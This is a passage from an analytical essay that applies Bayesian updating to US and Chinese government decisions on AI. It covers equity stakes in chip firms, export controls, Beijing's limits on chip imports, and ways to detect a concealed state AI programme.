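| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Intel, GlobalFoundries, xLight | Direct for some companies |
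| Quantum computing | Nine companies in a single week | Mostly speculative |
| Nuclear power, including fusion | Westinghouse, Helion, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Electricity for data centres |

The nine quantum deals were closer to draft terms than signed contracts, according to Roytburg. They still show what the administration was willing to announce. In July 2026 the Commerce Department offered $874 million to seven chip companies and made a minority stake a condition of the money "to enhance the return for the U.S. taxpayer". It did so despite the Republican criticism of the Intel deal (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). In October the department set a similar condition for four more companies, two of which are trying to generate power from nuclear fusion.

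These deals make the official reason for the Intel stake more believable than it seemed at the time. The forum writer doubted that a Republican government would take shares merely to get something back for its grants. This government has now done so repeatedly, including with companies that would be of little use in an AI emergency. If each stake were very damaging politically, the government would probably not have kept taking them in small start-ups.

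The pattern of deals can't test the idea of a hidden aim if a steel company, a magnet factory and a fusion start-up all count as preparation for AI. Many of the deals could be linked to AI. Data centres need electricity, and CSIS connects the administration's nuclear plans with demand from AI. Minerals go into electronics, and xLight is developing lasers for making advanced chips. A narrower idea, that the government wants control over AI hardware, is easier to test, because a government with that aim would start with the companies that matter most to AI hardware. CSIS noted after the Intel deal that the government had taken no shares in Nvidia or its rival AMD, and had instead accepted a portion of their revenue from China.

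Another objection is that the Intel deal may have led to the later ones by showing Trump that the company would agree and that Republicans would tolerate it. If so, the number of later deals exaggerates how likely the first was. This is fair, but the U.S. Steel and MP Materials deals came before Intel, so the government was already taking stakes for reasons that had little to do with AI.

### Updating the estimate

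Suppose an observer in August 2025 gave a 20 percent chance that influential officials wanted control over chip production for an AI emergency. Suppose the observer also gave a government with this aim a 10 percent chance of taking a stake in Intel, and a government without it a 2 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is then 5, so the stake raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.25, a probability of 56 percent. On these numbers, the forum writer would have understated the evidence by calling the stake a weak indicator.

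By late 2026 the observer has seen this administration take dozens of other stakes and realises that it does so readily. The observer now thinks the chance that the government would take a stake in Intel was 50 percent if it had the aim and 35 percent if it did not.

| | Chance of a stake with the aim | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it seemed in August 2025 | 10% | 2% | 5 | 56% |
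| After the later stakes | 50% | 35% | 1.43 | 26% |

The observer starts the second calculation from 20 percent again, rather than 56, because they are correcting their first reading of the same event. Most of the apparent evidence came from the observer underestimating how willing this government was to own shares.

All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody could measure them precisely. The chance of a stake without the aim matters most. If the observer keeps the chance with the aim at 50 percent and changes only the other figure, the estimate moves a long way:

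| Chance of a stake without the aim | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 86% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 35% | 26% |
| 50% | 20% |

The 35 percent figure also depends on which companies the observer compares with Intel. It would be far too high for a randomly chosen American company, because the government has taken shares in very few of them. But Intel was waiting for billions of dollars from a programme that the president disliked. For companies in that position, 35 percent may even be too low, because the Commerce Department later often made shares a condition of its awards.

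When the ratio is close to 1, the result depends mostly on the starting estimate. With a ratio of 1.43, an observer who began at 5 percent would end at 7 percent, and one who began at 50 percent would end at 59 percent. The deal would leave their estimates slightly further apart.

The calculation so far leaves out the terms of the contract. Suppose that a government with the hidden aim, once it had decided to take a stake, would accept one without control rights 20 percent of the time, and that a government without the aim would do so 60 percent of the time. The lack of control rights is then one-third as likely if the government has the aim as if it does not, which would lower the estimate from 26 percent to about 11 percent. The foundry warrant might raise it slightly. On these figures, an observer who had read the contract would think the hidden aim less likely than before the deal.

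The lawsuit could still produce better evidence than any count of the stakes the government takes later. If a Commerce Department memo from the summer of 2025 about who should get Intel's chips in an AI emergency came out in the lawsuit, the estimate should rise sharply, because officials without that aim would have had little reason to write it.

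## Case study: chip controls and state AI policy in Washington and Beijing

The Intel stake was a single decision, so its value as evidence depended on a guess about how readily the government buys shares. Washington and Beijing have each made a long series of decisions about AI chips and models. An observer can learn more from a series, because an aim that explains one decision may fail to explain the next.

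The observer still has to work out which decisions a government meant as messages. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, examines this problem in signals about military AI, "democratic AI" and companies' language models. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists the lesson that not all signals are intentional. Costs can be unintentional too. American officials promoted AI that protects civil liberties to show their commitment to those values, but this also risked a breach with partners who did not share them. The officials may not have expected such a breach, so it would not prove their commitment.

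Companies may also weigh costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries. One of the study's examples is Anthropic, which delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar one. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner interpret the delay as a costly sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid a rush in which developers cut corners. A foreign government that saw only the late release could not have told whether Anthropic had held the product back or had been slow to build it.

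This difference matters for export controls because the officials who impose them bear little of the cost. If the United States bans a sale, the chipmaker loses the revenue and the government loses only some tax. A large loss in the company's accounts therefore doesn't show that the ban cost the officials much.

### Eight American decisions

Freethink's *Governing AGI* traces the current US controls to a 2018 law that gave the government permanent authority to control exports. The table lists the main decisions since 2022.

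| Date | Decision | Who decided | Main cost | Beliefs about AI that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on selling China the fastest AI chips and some chipmaking tools | Biden administration | Lost sales for American companies | AI will matter a great deal to armies and economies |
| January 2025 | Licences for AI chips in most of the world, and for some AI models | Biden administration, in its last days | Protests from industry and allies | Advanced AI is near, and a lead in it would last |
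| April to July 2025 | Halt on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then a reversal | Trump administration | Three months of lost sales | Almost any |
| December 2025 | Licences to sell China the stronger H200 chip | President Trump | Unease in the president's own party | AI is an ordinary industry, or the American lead is safe |
| June 2026 | Voluntary framework for the government to see new models before release | President Trump | Very little | Some models carry serious risks |
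| June to July 2026 | Forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models, which returned after 19 days | Commerce Department | Lost business for Anthropic, and less trust from AI companies | Today's models are already dangerous or valuable |
| October 2026 | A government task force on AI | President Trump | Officials' time | Almost any |
| November 2026 | Limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries | Treasury and the National Security Council | Lost sales, and friction with friendly countries | Computing power matters wherever it is |

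The 2022 ban came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes the historian Chris Miller, who says the ban's "real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. In public, the Commerce Department stressed Chinese military uses of advanced computing. These two reasons overlap, so nobody could have told from the ban alone how much officials expected of AI.

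Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, partly drove the 2022 controls and grew among senior officials after ChatGPT appeared. The later controls fit this account. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied to most of the world and covered even the numerical weights that make up a trained model. A government worried only about Chinese missiles would hardly have needed it. However, the officials who issued the rule were about to leave office, so most of the burden of enforcing it would have fallen on their successors.

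The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration had halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to meet American export limits, that April and allowed them again three months later. Bargaining better explains the ban and its reversal, since no development in AI during those months would account for both, and Trump later asked Nvidia for a share of the revenue.

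Under the H200 licences, exports to China could not exceed half of the amount sold to American customers, and the US government would collect 25 percent of the price, Brookings reports. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

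The sales had a political cost. In January 2026 the Republican-chaired House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for certain chips, over White House opposition (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). Most Republicans avoided criticising the president in public, but Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) cited sources who said unease was growing in private. As with the Intel stake, this cost does not establish the president's motive.

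The government's decisions about AI models started later. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of a model at the government's request.

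The withdrawal is better evidence of concern about AI than the framework is, because it disrupted a leading American company's business. But officials could have had several aims. They may have feared what foreign users could do with the models, or they may have wanted to show companies that the voluntary framework was not entirely voluntary. The models returned after less than three weeks, which could mean that Anthropic had fixed a specific problem or that a demonstration of power had served its purpose.

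In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. "Super intelligence" is this administration's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in September to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officials now use the term whether or not they expect AI to surpass people, so the force's name is almost no evidence that they do (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

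### A rule that Commerce issued but did not write

As of November 2026, physical export controls had not stopped Chinese companies from renting American chips in data centres outside China. A new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 H200s. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

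The announcement is unusually informative about who wanted the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the rule. But its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A department proud of its rule would have little reason to add this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played them down in an interview described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

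The administration could easily have tightened the controls that month even if its expectations for AI had not changed, though the rule might mean that it had come to expect more. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and Republicans had lost the midterm elections. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions that Congress would closely examine the administration's record on chips.

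The eight decisions are hard to attribute to one expectation about AI. Policy changed with a new president, trade bargaining and a scandal. The Commerce Department forced American models off the market in June 2026, only weeks after approving large chip exports to China. A simpler explanation is that different officials were dealing with different problems, though one could also argue that these two decisions are consistent because hackers can misuse a model immediately, while an older chip helps a rival only slowly.

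### Would a government expecting superintelligence sell the chips?

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Biden, called the decision to approve H200 sales "nuts". Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* that chip policy depends largely on whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is near. If it is, the first country to build it might keep its lead, and computing power would help a country get there first. A government that believed this and still sold the chips would be giving a rival the means to win. Washington's approval of the sales therefore suggests that it did not believe this.

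Several of Trump's advisers had already said as much. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, thought that winning meant getting the world to use American technology. The sales fit these public statements, so an observer did not need to infer a hidden belief. Brookings defended the sales on the same grounds, arguing that AI progress had stalled, which proved wrong in the following months.

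The sales are weaker evidence than Sullivan's argument suggests, because a government that expected superintelligence might also have sold these particular chips. The H200 is considerably less powerful than Nvidia's best chips, which remained banned, and the cap on volume would keep more H200s in American hands than in Chinese ones. Sacks also argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China more reason to build its own. Someone who expected superintelligence in ten years could accept that argument more easily than someone who expected it in two.

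Suppose a government that expected superintelligence soon would approve limited sales of second-tier chips 25 percent of the time, and one that did not would approve them 60 percent of the time. An observer who had seen a 40 percent chance that Washington expected superintelligence soon should lower that estimate to about 22 percent after the sales. If Washington had instead sold its best chips without limit, the approval rates might be 5 and 30 percent, and the estimate should fall to 10 percent. The sales are therefore evidence that Washington does not expect superintelligence soon, though the conditions on them make that evidence weaker than the headlines implied.

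The number of approvals is also a poor measure of what China received. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and the government approved more than 879,000. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) dates these approvals to the six months from December 2025. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

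At least some people at the Commerce Department probably wanted the chips to reach China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. That would be odd if he saw the offer as an empty gesture, meant to gain some goodwill at little risk because officials knew Beijing would turn most of the chips away.

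The 25 percent fee also makes future refusals slightly better evidence that officials value keeping computing power from China. Before the fee, a ban cost the government very little. Now, if an H200 sells for $30,000, refusing a licence costs the government $7,500 for each chip that Beijing would have let in.

### What Beijing funds and what it turns away

China's support for its chip industry began long before the American controls. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and added a third round of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in May 2024. A separate fund of about 60 billion yuan for AI followed in January 2025. Given this early start, the controls cannot have created China's wish to make its own chips, although they probably strengthened it.

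China's main plan for using AI is the AI Plus initiative, which its cabinet, the State Council, published in August 2025. It calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Transformer notes that the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan's most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and deal with the effects of an ageing population.

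Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. When the United States began licensing the H200, China required its own import licences, which it grants case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, but that most of the chips the United States had licensed for each company had to stay outside mainland China. In November Bessent still described a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips.

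These limits reveal more about Beijing's aims than the chip funds do, because ordinary motives could explain the funds. By limiting imports, Beijing gave up computing power that its companies wanted and Washington was willing to let them buy. The sales Washington approved included 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power within a few years should have let its companies buy as many chips as they could.

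### Race, adoption, self-sufficiency or bargaining

Four aims could explain both countries' decisions: to lead in AI, to spread its use, to make their own chips and to win concessions. A government may have all four at once. The table shows which evidence fits each explanation and which does not.

| Explanation | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Race to advanced AI | For: the worldwide controls of January 2025. Against: the H200 licences | For: a goal of world leadership by 2030. Against: the limits on Nvidia imports |
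| Wide adoption | For: the policy of spreading American technology abroad. Against: new licences for five more countries | For: the AI Plus plan. Against: the import limits, which make computing power scarcer |
| Self-sufficiency | For: subsidies for chip factories. Against: it cannot explain restrictions on exports | For: the chip funds and the import limits. Against: the H200s that Beijing did admit |
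| Bargaining | For: the H20 reversal and the 25 percent fee. Against: a new rule that took effect on the day of a summit | For: import licences that Beijing can loosen at will. Against: chip funds that began in 2014 |

As Friedman recommended, an observer can estimate the chances of all four explanations together. Suppose each figure in the next table is the chance that an explanation is the main reason for Beijing's chip policy.

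| Explanation | Before | Chance of import limits if true | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to advanced AI | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Wide adoption | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Self-sufficiency | 25% | 80% | 51% |
| Bargaining | 15% | 50% | 19% |

On these figures, the import limits make self-sufficiency the leading explanation and halve the chance of a race. But Chinese companies could still use American chips in other countries. If a government in a race thought those chips were enough, it might limit imports 50 percent of the time. The chance of a race would then stay at about 31 percent, and self-sufficiency would reach only 41 percent.

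Washington's November rule allows a better test of Beijing's aims because it should make it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Beijing now has more reason to let H200s into the country if it mainly wants computing power quickly. If it mainly wants independence, it is likely to keep them out and accept slower progress. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the effect may not be visible until well into 2027.

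### Does the race account misread Beijing?

Transformer argues that Americans have projected their own ideas about AGI onto China. China's economic planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that spread through an economy over decades. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI also suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that surpasses people.

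Official documents are weak evidence about a hidden aim, however, because a government that feared tighter export controls would have good reason not to mention superintelligence in them. AI Plus is somewhat better evidence than a speech to foreigners, because ministries and local governments are supposed to carry it out, and misdirecting all of them to hide an aim would waste a lot of money and effort. But Beijing could sincerely want AI in every factory and also run a smaller project that the plan does not mention.

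Beijing's handling of its computing power reveals more about its aims. Transformer reports no concerted move to bring that power under central control, which the article considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI at scale. A government making such an effort would want its scarce chips in a few large clusters, because spreading them among competing companies would slow it down. The lack of centralisation is therefore good evidence against a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence against a race that Beijing has left to companies, as Washington largely has.

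There is also evidence for the race account. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and Beijing has an institute for general artificial intelligence. Chinese companies spend much less than American ones, but this does not show that their ambitions are low, because they have fewer chips and less capital. Zhipu, for example, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

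Many of the experts who doubt the race account described Chinese policy before most of the advances of 2026. Leaders who saw AI as a kind of electricity in 2025 may have changed their minds since. The evidence supports the view that Beijing was not organising a crash programme for superintelligence when it wrote AI Plus, but it is a much weaker guide to what Chinese leaders expect now.

### How a mistaken reading can come true

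Each government interprets the other's companies as well as its officials. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research quoted by Patell and Guest. In Washington, companies have encouraged belief in a Chinese state project. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

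Governments also tend to overlook how much their own actions caused the behavior they observe. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing is racing for superintelligence, and bans chip sales as a precaution. Beijing then builds more chip factories. If American analysts think a racing China would do this 80 percent of the time and a China that is not racing would do it 20 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4, and their estimate rises to 73 percent. But the ban gives China a strong reason to build factories even if it is not racing. If it would then build them 70 percent of the time, the ratio is only 1.14, and the estimate should rise only to 43 percent.

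The mistaken estimate of 73 percent could lead to tighter controls, which Beijing would see as an attempt to hold China down permanently. America's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that summer said the plan made it hard for people in China to argue for safety measures, according to Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America. If those people lose the argument, Chinese leaders may start the race that Washington feared. American analysts would then seem to have been right all along, even though China's aim had changed in response to American policy.

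The belief that early leads grow makes this more dangerous. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January 2026 that AI improves other AI, so that "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026)). Someone who believes this cannot safely wait for better evidence of a rival's aims, because by then the rival may be too far ahead to catch. The belief may be correct, but it makes acting on a poorly supported reading of those aims seem prudent, and such actions help to make the reading true.

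The two governments have taken some steps that could slow this process. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, and in November, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither promise requires either government to give up much, and neither government can easily check whether the other keeps the second one. The channel could still be useful if officials used it to explain puzzling actions before the other side settled on its own explanation.

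The signals from the November summit were also mixed. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a hug at the airport and Trump's praise for "my friend" Xi. The new limits on Chinese access to chips took effect the same day. A Chinese official who thought the friendship was genuine could blame the rule on Trump's subordinates, while one who distrusted Trump could dismiss the friendship as an act.

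### What a concealed AI programme would leave behind

A government that secretly wanted to build advanced AI would need chips, electricity, buildings and skilled people. A hundred thousand H200s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A site of that size needs a substation or its own power plant, and large cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

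*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways to detect such projects with little or no help from the suspected country: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It also describes how a government might evade each one. The research institute Epoch AI already tracks large data centres with satellite images and building permits, and estimates their power from visible cooling equipment. This work suggests that a government would struggle to hide a very large data centre, but finding one does not reveal what its computers are doing.

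Counting chips would not help much, because the commercial market is so large. If companies in a country add 400,000 AI chips a year, and outsiders can estimate this figure only to within 10 percent, a secret programme with 20,000 chips would be half the size of the margin of error. Customs records would not show how buyers use their chips. Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, could use the chips it buys to run games, chatbots or military software.

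Unusual features of a site are more informative than its size. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a government has a secret programme, and then finds a large data centre on a military base, with its own power plant and no known customers. If a government with such a programme would build a site like this 30 percent of the time, and a government without one would do so 2 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 15 and the estimate rises to 44 percent. The observer would learn almost nothing from another large data centre near a city, since companies would build it whether or not the government had a secret programme.

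A careful government would therefore rent part of a commercial site instead of building its own. It would need no new construction, its electricity use would be hidden in the company's bill, and the company could order the chips. American officials face a similar problem in enforcing the November rule, which depends on data centre operators knowing who their customers are and who owns those customers. The US government may not need to rent computers at all, because the testing framework lets it examine companies' best models before the public sees them.

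A government can hide chips in a commercial data centre more easily than it can hide researchers. The Manhattan Project drew so many physicists away from American universities that colleagues noticed the empty offices. A large state AI programme might take well-known researchers from universities and companies. As with the silence that Flyorov noticed, the evidence would be strongest if many specialists in one subject disappeared at the same time and no company announced that it had hired them.
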